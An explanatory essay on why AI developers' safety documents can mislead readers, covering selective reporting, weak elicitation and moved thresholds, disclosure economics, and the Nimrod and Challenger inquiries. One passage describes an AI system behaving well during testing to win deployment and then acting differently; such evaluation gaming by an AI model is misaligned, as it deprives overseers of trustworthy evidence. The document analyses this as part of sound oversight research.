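# Keeping AI safety documentation honest when it is written to persuade

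## What AI safety documents are and why their authors want a particular verdict

Companies that build large AI models publish documents about the dangers of those models. Such a document typically describes what the model can do, how the company tested it, what safeguards it has and how much risk remains. The company that built the model nearly always writes the document, and it usually hopes readers will reach a particular verdict. That hope is an advocacy incentive. It does not make the verdict false, since a company with strong commercial reasons to call its model safe may have built a safe one. But a careful reader has to ask separately whether the verdict is true and whether the evidence in the document is good enough to support it.

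### The four kinds of document

The oldest kind of safety document in machine learning is the model card. During the 2010s developers released models while saying very little about how well they worked or for whom, and outsiders discovered some of the failures only afterwards. For example, commercial face-recognition systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed to remedy this with a record of one or two pages to accompany each model. The record lists intended and unsuitable uses, describes the test data, and breaks down the results by groups such as age and sex. One of the paper's sample cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, showed that the program was wrong much more often when it judged an older man to be smiling.

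Even model cards, the most modest of these documents, are partly sales documents. Mitchell and colleagues intended them for many readers, including policymakers and people whom a model's output affects, but also expected that developers might publish cards because they help potential users choose a model. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, provides some evidence that they were right. It included an intervention study, which found that the cards had a moderate effect on downloads.

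A system card is a long report that a developer publishes with a new model, covering its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages. (Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable is on general sale, while Mythos has looser safeguards and goes to vetted users.) Simula, a Norwegian research centre, calls such cards an important mechanism for public accountability in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Customers and journalists read them, and so do regulators, now that California and the European Union have disclosure laws. Because a system card comes out alongside the model, outside readers can criticise the decision to release the model but cannot stop it.

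In a risk report, a developer estimates the total risk from all its models, whether high or low. Developers write these reports on a schedule rather than for each product. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, calls for one every three to six months and requires the company to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and a designated officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may deploy, and the board of directors learns of their decision afterwards. The board must give its own approval only if the argument relies heavily on the claim that other developers' models pose the risk anyway.

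*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer writes the case, a reviewer checks it, and a board or a regulator uses it to decide whether the project may go ahead. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Safety cases come from outside computing. Regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally asked engineers to follow fixed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that engineers could obey every rule without thinking through the safety of the whole plant, and safety cases emerged as the alternative. Critics of safety cases say they give false assurance, as the British inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft argued at length. Buhl and colleagues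 concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

These kinds of document overlap. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, effectively makes a safety case about the danger of a model acting against its developer's intentions, without calling it one. It sets out a series of numbered claims, the first of which is "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and uses them to support an overall assessment of risk.

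### Evidence, inference and verdict

Every AI safety document that does more than list scores has three layers. The evidence is what the developer tested and found. The inference explains why those findings bear on risk. The verdict is the judgement of whether the risk is acceptable.

The September system card contains an example. Anthropic's policy calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, defined as the ability to stand in for the world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. To find out whether Mythos 5.1 had reached it, Anthropic asked outside and in-house experts to work through scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights worthy of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third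 gave it 0. None of the experts gave it a 4. From these ratings, and from reviewers' complaints about weak original ideas and mistakes that only an expert would catch, Anthropic inferred that the model could not replace the scarce specialists. It concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model fell below the threshold, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

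A reader can accept every rating and still doubt the conclusion drawn from them. The same card describes an exercise in which five biologists, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and its partner in the exercise concluded that generalists with the model largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario, while specialists kept a modest edge. A reader who started from that result might well think the model is closer to the threshold than the panel's ratings suggest. But a plant pathologist in a tabletop exercise falls some way short of the world's few leading specialists, and designing a defence is a different task from making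 a weapon.

A reader can also accept the verdict but doubt a step in the reasoning. The research organisation METR, which evaluates AI models, examined the part of the August report about AI systems speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) endorses the company's conclusion that catastrophic risk was low, but the reviewers thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Most readers will never see that distinction, because the verdict reaches them without the other two layers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), a news story on the same report, prominently reported that a single phrase had changed from "very low" to "low".

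### Where the incentive comes from

The plainest reason for wanting a particular verdict is that the people who draft the document work for a company that wants to release the model. In Anthropic's procedure, the executive who judges the risk assessment also decides on deployment. The sums at stake are large. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from an organisation that campaigns against Anthropic's conduct, reports that the company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Investors are therefore among the readers, but writing for them does not only encourage reassurance, because a company that sells shares has legal reasons to spell out what could go wrong. *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors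 its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

Developers can also choose their own tests. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of the September model in-house. Buhl and colleagues reasonably count it as a strength of safety cases that developers, who know their systems best, may pick the methods that suit them. But this freedom also lets a developer who wants a particular verdict pick methods that favor it.

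Readers cannot rerun the tests. The expert panel generally worked with an early version of the model from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards, which the public cannot access. Anthropic's policy also lets the company redact the public risk report to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other reasons, although it must disclose that each redaction exists. The policy sets sensible conditions for outside reviewers, who must have no financial stake in the company. But it automatically requires a full outside review only when the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research, and Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed it. In other cases, the company must arrange a review if asked by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that it briefs on the risk reports alongside the board, but that review may stay private or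 cover only part of the report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute, welcomes the transparency of risk reports but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

An author may sometimes want a model to look dangerous, because dangerous models are usually powerful and powerful models sell. In April 2026 Anthropic explained in the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, that a large increase in capabilities had led it to withhold the model from general release and offer it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. That may have been simple caution, but it also effectively advertised that the company had something nobody else could buy, and the published explanation is consistent with either motive. The verdict that serves a developer best is probably "very capable and adequately controlled". An author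 who wants that verdict will hope for high scores in the chapter on programming and low ones in the chapter on weapons, so the bias is likely to change direction within a single document.

### Five ways to mislead without a false sentence

Outright fabrication is rare, and an author who wants a particular verdict seldom needs it. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan (2024) reviewed announcements from several leading laboratories and concluded that their specific claims about test results were almost always correct, but their headline claims were often misleading. Chan, a safety researcher, was writing mainly about product announcements, but the same misleading techniques apply to safety documents with little change.

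An author can favour a verdict by choosing which tests to report. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o in 2024, it reported six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for a rival model about two months earlier, and Chan wondered whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four. An author arguing that a model is dangerous would favour tests that it fails. But dropping a test is not suspicious in itself. In the September card, Anthropic announced that it would retire an evaluation of whether models can get round the screening of DNA orders, because it doubted that the scores reflected real biological success. Mythos 5.1 had scored below the level of concern on that evaluation, so the company was giving up a reassuring result.

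Weak elicitation is harder to spot. Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to draw out a model's full ability, and it affects the score. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on a broad test of academic knowledge when OpenAI prompted it to reason step by step, and 87.2% when it was tested the same way as its competitors. The announcement compared the higher figure with the scores of rivals tested without such prompting. In a test for dangerous abilities, the developer has the opposite incentive, since weak elicitation produces a reassuringly low score. Refusals also lower scores, because a model that declines to answer questions about weapons will do badly on them whatever it knows. For this reason, Anthropic took several of its scores from the version without safeguards, though it disclosed that even this version occasionally refused or underperformed.

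A developer can also give correct figures but omit context that changes their meaning. In early 2024 Anthropic compared its model Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4, using results OpenAI had published a year earlier. OpenAI had since released improved versions, and Chan found that one of them beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had scores. Chan had used the models and still thought Opus was slightly better, so Anthropic's conclusion was probably true even though the comparison was poor evidence for it.

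Authors can frame a result by how they label it. Anthropic tested whether the September model, again without its safeguards, could run a campaign of political influence, and the score fell within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, on the grounds that models had reached the ceiling of the test and that the targets were simulated people. Both are fair objections, but a reader would like to know whether Anthropic would also have called a score below the range inconclusive, given the same simulated people, or would have treated it as reassuring.

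The last technique is to move the threshold a result must cross to count as bad news. The threshold can be statistical. OpenAI once studied whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack, and divided the task into five stages. By Chan's account, the combined improvement across the whole task was statistically significant. OpenAI instead treated the stages as five unrelated tests and applied the usual correction for multiple tests, which guards against chance findings by requiring stronger evidence from each. This made the threshold five times stricter, and OpenAI reported no significant effect. The threshold can also be set by policy. If a developer redefines a capability threshold as its models approach it, "not crossed" may be true under the new definition and false under the old. The August Risk Report has sections on updated thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons,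 openly listed in its table of contents, which at least allows readers to compare the old thresholds with the new.

### Deception and motivated reasoning

An author can use any of these techniques to deceive, believing or strongly suspecting that the evidence points the other way and arranging the document so that readers will not notice. But an entirely sincere author can produce the same document through motivated reasoning, in which the wish for a verdict steers the search for evidence without the author being aware of it. Such an author stops testing after a welcome result but looks for flaws in the test after an unwelcome one. Confirmation bias, the closely related tendency to seek and weigh evidence in favour of a conclusion already held, does not require a financial interest.

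Mitchell and colleagues warned that a model card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)" and doubted that any standard format could soon prevent misleading accounts of results, "whether intended or unintended". Chan also cautioned that exaggeration need not be deliberate. For instance, OpenAI often updated its models without much announcement, so a rival acting in good faith could struggle to find the right version for a comparison.

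Readers usually cannot tell from a document whether its author is deceiving them or sincerely believes what they want to be true. The difference matters mostly for the remedy. Penalties for false statements may deter a deceiver, who knows there is something to hide, but they do little about an author who believes every word. In that case, someone who does not want the same verdict has to choose some of the tests or attack the argument before the document is released.

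Candour is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a former sceptic of the practice, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the August report contained a good deal of new information, some of it alarming, that the company had not been obliged to disclose. Mowshowitz took the report as moderately good news, presuming that Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst. The September system card also includes unflattering findings, such as that the new model is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors. Such admissions are evidence against wholesale concealment, but much weaker evidence against motivated reasoning, because an author can report every flaw the tests found and still have stopped testing too soon.

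## What economic theory predicts about interested authors

An author who wants a particular verdict may still end up telling readers everything. Economists reached this result around 1980 while studying sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. The result depends on conditions that AI developers' documents mostly don't meet. Economists later studied authors who choose what to investigate as well as what to disclose, and judges who hear from several interested parties.

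### Why silence should count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers can tell that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but cannot lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the box has no label, the buyer should assume it is empty. Buyers therefore offer a price based on the smallest number of apples consistent with the label, so any seller with more than that gains by stating the exact number. Economists call this unravelling.

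Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proved a similar result for a "persuasion game," in which a salesman or a regulated firm shows selected data to a buyer or a regulator. The salesman may withhold any of the data but may not misreport it. As long as the buyer responds sensibly to every possible report, the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase.

If this held for AI, the incentive to persuade would do little harm. If a system card left out a test of whether the model helps with biological weapons, readers would assume the worst possible result, so a developer with any better result would publish it. The law would only need to prohibit lying. Grossman concluded that there is no case for compelling disclosure where disclosure costs nothing, but told readers to treat that conclusion with "extreme caution" because disclosure often costs something.

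### Where the argument fails for AI documents

Unravelling requires claims that an outsider can check, such as a count of apples, but few readers of a system card can rerun its tests. A ban on lying also doesn't rule out claims too vague to be false. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, and "adequate safeguards" is not much more precise. Grossman suggested that sellers who cannot prove quality could offer a warranty instead, since buyers can infer that a seller who refuses to pay for breakdowns expects some. Warranties would probably help little with the worst risks from AI, because many victims of a catastrophe would not be customers and the damage could exceed anything the developer could pay.

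Full unravelling also requires disclosure to be free. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists security, trade secrets and privacy among the interests weighed against transparency, though it adds that companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use. Even a modest cost stops the unravelling early. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that a seller earns whatever quality buyers believe in, and that disclosure costs 10. Sellers above 20 will disclose and the rest will stay silent. Buyers value a silent seller at 10, the average for that group, so a seller at exactly 20 earns 10 whether or not it discloses. The worst fifth of the market stays hidden, and that is the part buyers most need to know about.

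The failure that matters most for AI is probably that readers do not know which evidence exists. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, build on a 1985 idea of the economist Dye, that an author may have no evidence and cannot prove it. Silence might then mean either that the developer never ran the test or that it disliked the result. Say that readers put the probability that the developer ran it at p, that results are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, with higher being safer, and that the developer hides every result below s. A reader who meets silence averages over the two explanations, and at the developer's point of indifference that average equals s:

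s = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (s/100) × (s/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × (s/100)]

If p is 0.5, s is about 41, so a developer with a result of 5 stays silent and rational readers treat the model as if it had scored 41. If p rises to 0.9, s falls to 24. It falls to zero only when readers are certain that the test took place (p = 1).

Outsiders usually cannot be certain why a developer has not disclosed something. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on what they had made public, and acknowledged that a company might keep a promise without publishing evidence of it. Some companies may also lack the authority to disclose information they have shared with governments or other companies, so an honest developer can leave the same gaps in its public record as a secretive one.

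Readers must also know what the author wants them to believe. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a decision maker may need to hear from only one interested party, provided the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed about both the relevant variables and that party's preferences. With apples the preference is obvious, but an AI developer may want a high score on one test and a low score on another. A reader who does not know which the developer wanted on a biology test cannot tell which score to assume if none is reported.

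Finally, readers have to treat missing information as a bad sign, and many do not. According to *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), makers of healthy food tend to publish nutrition labels voluntarily while makers of unhealthy food often leave them off. Leaving them off would be pointless if shoppers assumed the worst. According to the same study, AI suppliers can curate model cards and benchmark results in this way. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, gave companies 32% for information about risks, less than for information about capabilities. That gap would be hard to sustain if customers assumed the worst about every missing risk result.

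Some pressures favour disclosure. Concealment can be expensive if an auditor or a whistleblower exposes it. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) adds that uncertainty about the cost of disclosure can lead authors to disclose unfavourable news systematically.

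### Choosing what to find out

In Grossman's and Milgrom's games, the author already has the evidence and decides only how much of it to show. An AI developer also decides which tests to run and how. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines how much an author can influence a reader only by designing the investigation, if the reader knows the design and sees the true result.

Their example is a prosecutor who must report everything an investigation finds but may choose whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The judge initially believes that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts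 60% of defendants, knowing that half of those convicted are innocent.

The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose that a new model is safe with probability 0.8, and that a regulator approves it only if the probability of safety is at least 0.9. The developer designs a test that every safe model passes and that an unsafe model passes with probability x. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model is safe, given that it passed, is

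0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2x)

The regulator approves if this is at least 0.9, so the developer needs

0.8 ≥ 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2x) = 0.72 + 0.18x

which gives x ≤ 0.08/0.18 = 4/9, or about 44%. The developer wants as many passes as possible, so it sets x at exactly that limit. The share of models that pass, and that the regulator approves, is then

0.8 + 0.2 × 4/9 = 8/9, or about 89%

Unsafe models make up (0.2 × 4/9) / (8/9) = 0.1, or one in ten, of those approved, even though the developer has reported every result truthfully.

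With no test, the regulator would have refused every model, and with a perfect test it would have approved 80%. The developer therefore gains a great deal from a perfect test and slightly more from the designed one. The designed test leaves the regulator no better off than refusing every model. The regulator's threshold of 0.9 implies that a wrong approval does nine times as much harm as a right approval does good. If a right approval is worth 1, the designed test brings benefits of 0.8 and harm of 0.089 × 9, which is also 0.8. A perfect test would have brought the same benefits with no harm.

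This example doesn't require anyone to hide anything. Before the test, the developer knows no more than the regulator does, and it may sincerely think the test is fair. Weak elicitation could produce the same pattern of errors, since it lets some dangerous models pass but never fails a safe one. A pass is equally weak evidence of safety for every approved model, even though nine in ten approvals are correct and a defender of the developer could cite that as a good record.

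The result depends heavily on the probability of safety the regulator requires. In general, the developer can win approval for a share of models equal to the prior probability of safety divided by this threshold, here 0.8/0.9. If the regulator required 0.99, the developer could get only 4% of unsafe models approved, and one approved model in a hundred would be unsafe. The regulator's default decision matters even more. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that an author cannot gain from persuasion if the reader already does what the author wants. On this account, a developer that may release its model unless somebody proves it dangerous has no reason to run an informative test. This is an argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer, as safety cases do.

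Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the author cannot distort or suppress the result, and they think this assumption fits some settings well. For example, medical researchers who want to publish a randomised trial in a leading journal must register it before they enrol any patients. A developer that runs private evaluations can adjust them after seeing early results. Fixing the tests in advance would prevent that, but it would not be enough. The developer in the example did fix its test in advance, and 44% of unsafe models still passed because the developer had also designed the test.

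### Reporting only the passes

A developer with no influence over the design of any test can still choose which results to mention. Suppose that an unsafe model passes each of five independent tests with probability 0.3. It fails all five with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so it passes at least one with probability

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

The developer can then truthfully report that the model passed a test which unsafe models fail 70% of the time.

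How much this should reassure a regulator depends on what they know about the other four tests. Suppose the prior is still 0.8 and a safe model passes each test with probability 0.9. A regulator who thinks there was only one test will put the probability of safety at 0.72/(0.72 + 0.06), or 92%, and approve. A regulator who knows that the developer ran five tests and would report any pass will put it at 83%, barely above the prior, and refuse. A regulator who sees that the model failed the other four will put it below 1%.

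If the regulator always makes the naive assumption, it will approve 97% of models, and 17% of those it approves will be unsafe. Both figures are higher than in the test-design example, where the regulator approved 89% of models and 10% of those were unsafe. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that no other form of communication benefits an author more than the best-designed test, but their proof assumes rational readers who understand how the author behaves. An author can do better than the best-designed test allows when readers do not know about the missing tests.

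The 83% figure assumes the tests are independent. Tests of the same model often share weaknesses, such as poor elicitation. If all five always had the same result, the unsafe model would pass at least one only 30% of the time. But a developer may have more than five results to choose from, and with ten independent tests the probability rises to 97%.

Milgrom analysed a version of this problem where the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data. The salesman reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported. This defence works only if the buyer knows how many items the salesman had. Milgrom suggested studying the case where the buyer cannot verify that number, but did not explore it. Readers of AI documents are usually in that position. Publishing more may not help them. Grossman worried that broad disclosure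 laws would lead sellers to release so much material, some of it irrelevant, that buyers could no longer judge quality from it. A reader with one afternoon for a 200-page system card has a similar difficulty.

### Opposing advocates and neutral investigators

A judge who cannot trust one interested author might listen to two who disagree. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between parties with sufficiently opposed interests can reduce the judge's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication. If a developer and a critic hold the same evidence, any finding that hurts one helps the other, so one of them will want to produce it and the judge does not have to guess what is missing. But they also found that competition is not generally enough when the judge is naive or poorly informed. For instance, two parties who both want the model released may leave out the same test.

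In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) based their case for opposed parties on the effort people put into searching for evidence. For example, a judge may have to decide whether to loosen a model's safeguards, tighten them or leave them alone. There may be evidence for loosening and evidence for tightening, and a search for either succeeds half the time. If the judge receives both kinds, or neither, the safeguards stay as they are. The judge cannot observe how hard anyone searches and can base pay only on the decision.

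A neutral investigator who earns a bonus whenever the judge changes something has little incentive to search for evidence on both sides. If each search succeeds with probability 0.5, searching one side earns the bonus with probability 0.5. Searching both earns it only when exactly one search succeeds, because discoveries on opposite sides cancel out, and the probability of that is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Suppose the judge instead hires two advocates and pays each only if the decision goes that advocate's way. Searching raises each advocate's chance of payment from zero to 0.25, even if the opponent searches too. Together, the advocates search both sides because neither risks undermining their own discovery. *Partisan Advocates*, which extends this line of work, finds that people who already favour one side cost less to hire than impartial ones. A critic who wants a model held back may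 therefore need little payment to look for its flaws.

The argument for opposed advocates is weaker when the alternative is a neutral investigator who cares about the truth, or whose employer can see and reward thorough work. It also depends on the judge being able to set the advocates' pay. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) drops that assumption and finds that a judge can do better with one biased expert than with two opposed ones, because each expert decides how much to spend on looking for evidence, and having an opponent can reduce that spending.

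Opponents can also discourage each other from disclosing what they already know. In the 2026 paper by Kartik and colleagues, an author who must pay to disclose good news expects an informative opponent to move the judge towards the truth anyway, so paying seems less worthwhile. Adding a second party can then leave the judge worse off, even if the two parties want opposite things. If concealing information costs money instead, an additional party always helps the judge, because an author hiding bad news expects the opponent's evidence to lower the judge's opinion and so gains less by hiding it. For AI, this suggests that outside critics and penalties for concealment would reinforce each other.

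The direction and strength of the parties' interests matter too. *A Model Of Expertise* considers two perfectly informed experts who give advice one after the other. It finds that consulting both is always worthwhile if they lean in opposite directions and never worthwhile if they lean the same way. A developer's own consultants may therefore add little if they share its wish to release the model. Even opponents may put unequal effort into searching for evidence if one has more at stake, as an AI company usually does against a small research group. Kusterer and Wambach (2019) found that limiting the number of issues in dispute can make the two sides' efforts more equal and increase the total. That would favour an argument about a few specified claims over one about a whole system card. None of this overcomes unequal access, because a critic who cannot test the model without its safeguards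 has little evidence to bring, however strong the motive. Experiments on debate are needed to establish how well real judges cope with such imbalances.

### How large the distortion might be

Theory is good at identifying which conditions matter, such as who designed a test, whether readers know about every test that was run, what happens if the developer offers no evidence, and whether anyone with the opposite interest has access to the model. It cannot measure how badly actual documents mislead people. The 44% in the test-design example assumes that the developer can tune the test's errors exactly as it likes. Real testers have much less control, and some developers would choose a perfect test if they had one, in which case no unsafe model would pass. The 83% in the selective-reporting example depends just as much on the assumed pass rate and on the independence of the tests.

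These theories also treat the product as passive. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) sketches a game in which the AI system may behave well during a test in order to reach deployment, then act differently. A well-designed test prevents this by making testing and deployment indistinguishable to the system. Without such a test, even an unbiased developer could publish a misleading passing result.

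Field data offer limited help in estimating the size of the effect. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) calls the non-experimental evidence on Bayesian persuasion "quite sparse". It proposes a way to check whether observed decisions fit the theory without assuming what the author wants. But a good fit would not be enough to estimate how many unsafe models a regulator had approved. That would also require evidence about what developers left out, how they chose their tests and what happened after release.

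## Accident inquiries and the dispute over safety cases

Outsiders rarely learn what a safety document omits. They sometimes do after a disaster, because investigators with official backing can question the authors, read the working papers and compare the document with what went wrong. Engineers still argue about one such inquiry, into the loss of a British military aircraft and the safety case that should have prevented it.

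### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006, one Nimrod, XV230, took on 22,000 pounds of fuel from a tanker over Afghanistan. According to the defence secretary's statement to Parliament, reprinted in BATTLESPACE Updates' *Parliamentary Questions* (2007), the crew received warnings of fire and smoke about 90 seconds later, and the aircraft exploded about six minutes after that. All 14 people on board died.

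The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out why. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) confirmed that leaking fuel, most likely an overflow from the refuelling, had met a very hot air duct in a bay of the lower fuselage. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no fire suppression system. The manufacturers had fitted the original duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and made in-flight refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989. The danger was therefore well over a decade old when work began on the safety case, which was supposed to find such dangers.

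The Nimrod safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod carried out the last, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. All three failed, according to the review's executive summary, reprinted as Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished its work and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's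 reports. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. When the team later worked through the outstanding hazards itself, it classed H73 as "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader afterwards said the analysis had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

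The safety case gave the fatal hazard a number and marked it as unresolved, but nobody assessed it properly. Haddon-Cave blamed the assumption, shared by nearly everyone involved, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case therefore became a paperwork exercise to confirm what people already believed. The people preparing it collected old design documents that would demonstrate safety and did not look for gaps. When a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, during the work, nobody considered what this implied for the safety case, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, an article by a safety specialist whom Haddon-Cave consulted. The engineers and aircrew at the Nimrods' home base might have objected, but nobody involved them. Very few of them knew that the safety case existed,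 as Haddon-Cave (2017) told an audience of nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

Deception and wishful thinking both contributed. BAE's managers knew they had kept information from their customer. The ministry's team, as far as the summary shows, believed its own rating of hazard H73, and it had its own reasons to want the aircraft flying. Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry stop outsourcing safety cases and write them in-house, but the ministry's in-house team had rated the fatal hazard tolerable.

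The same safety case covered the other Nimrods of this type, and they went on flying. XV230 would probably have been retired before September 2006 if its replacement had not been delayed. The safety case's conclusion would then have looked correct, despite the same gaps in its evidence.

Haddon-Cave thought military safety cases in general had similar faults: consultants padded them to justify their invoices, trivial hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the process rather than the substance. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, also described a ministry that rewarded conformity over awkward questions. Lord Cullen, a judge who investigated a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, had already heard much the same complaints about railway safety cases and reported on them from 2001, the year work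 on the Nimrod case began. A former railway inspector told his inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

### The Challenger estimates

Managers can reach a confident verdict without a safety case. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, he wrote that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a given flight ran from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that if the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

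Estimates for the shuttle's main engines varied almost as much. NASA's managers put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, while the agency's engineers, who reported to them, put it at 1 in 300. The manufacturer's engineers said 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The manufacturer's engineers were more optimistic than the other engineers, but even they thought failure ten times as likely as the managers did.

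The shuttle's record could not settle the matter. It had completed 24 flights before Challenger's last one. If the true risk was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was

0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79

and if the risk was 1 in 100,000, the chance was almost exactly 1. A run of successes that is nearly as likely under either estimate is very weak evidence for the lower one. The Nimrod's 30 years were a much longer record, but part of it came from before the later modifications and the heavier flying of the years around 2000.

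The record also contained warnings, which managers read as reassurance. On some earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, in one case by a third of the ring's radius. NASA argued that this left a safety factor of three, since the ring could have eroded three times as far before it failed. Feynman replied that the designers had never meant the rings to erode, so the erosion showed that something was wrong and was no basis for a safety factor. A failed ring destroyed Challenger. Similarly, the Nimrod's crews and engineers had tolerated fuel leaks since the 1970s and had come to treat them as normal.

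Feynman wrote that the managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to the government to protect their funding, or may have sincerely believed their figure, having somehow failed to hear their own engineers. He did not decide between the two explanations in the appendix. The shuttle's later record was closer to the engineers' estimate. By its retirement in 2011 the shuttle had flown 135 times, and NASA had lost two flights with their crews, or about one in 68. At the engineers' estimated risk of 1 in 100, the chance of losing at least two in 135 flights is about 39%. At the managers' 1 in 100,000, it is about one in a million.

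### Whether asking for proof of safety creates the bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the people who wrote the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft were set the wrong task. Someone who has to argue that a system is safe starts from the conclusion, which invites confirmation bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises her criticisms, which also cover timing. Many developers write the case once the system is finished. By then a serious flaw is expensive to fix, so the pressure to show that the system is safe is greatest.

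In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson argued that engineers already try to build safe systems and to satisfy themselves that they have done so, so a safety analyst who does the same adds little and should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. Leveson's method for doing this is called system-theoretic process analysis. The analyst lists unacceptable losses, such as deaths, and the states of the system that could lead to them, then asks how each command that a person or computer can give could bring about one of those states. A command may be dangerous if it is not given, if it is given in the wrong circumstances or at the wrong time, or if it stops too soon or goes on too long. The analyst then works out what could cause each of these errors and how a design change might prevent it. The method doesn't require anyone to defend a claim that the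 whole system is safe.

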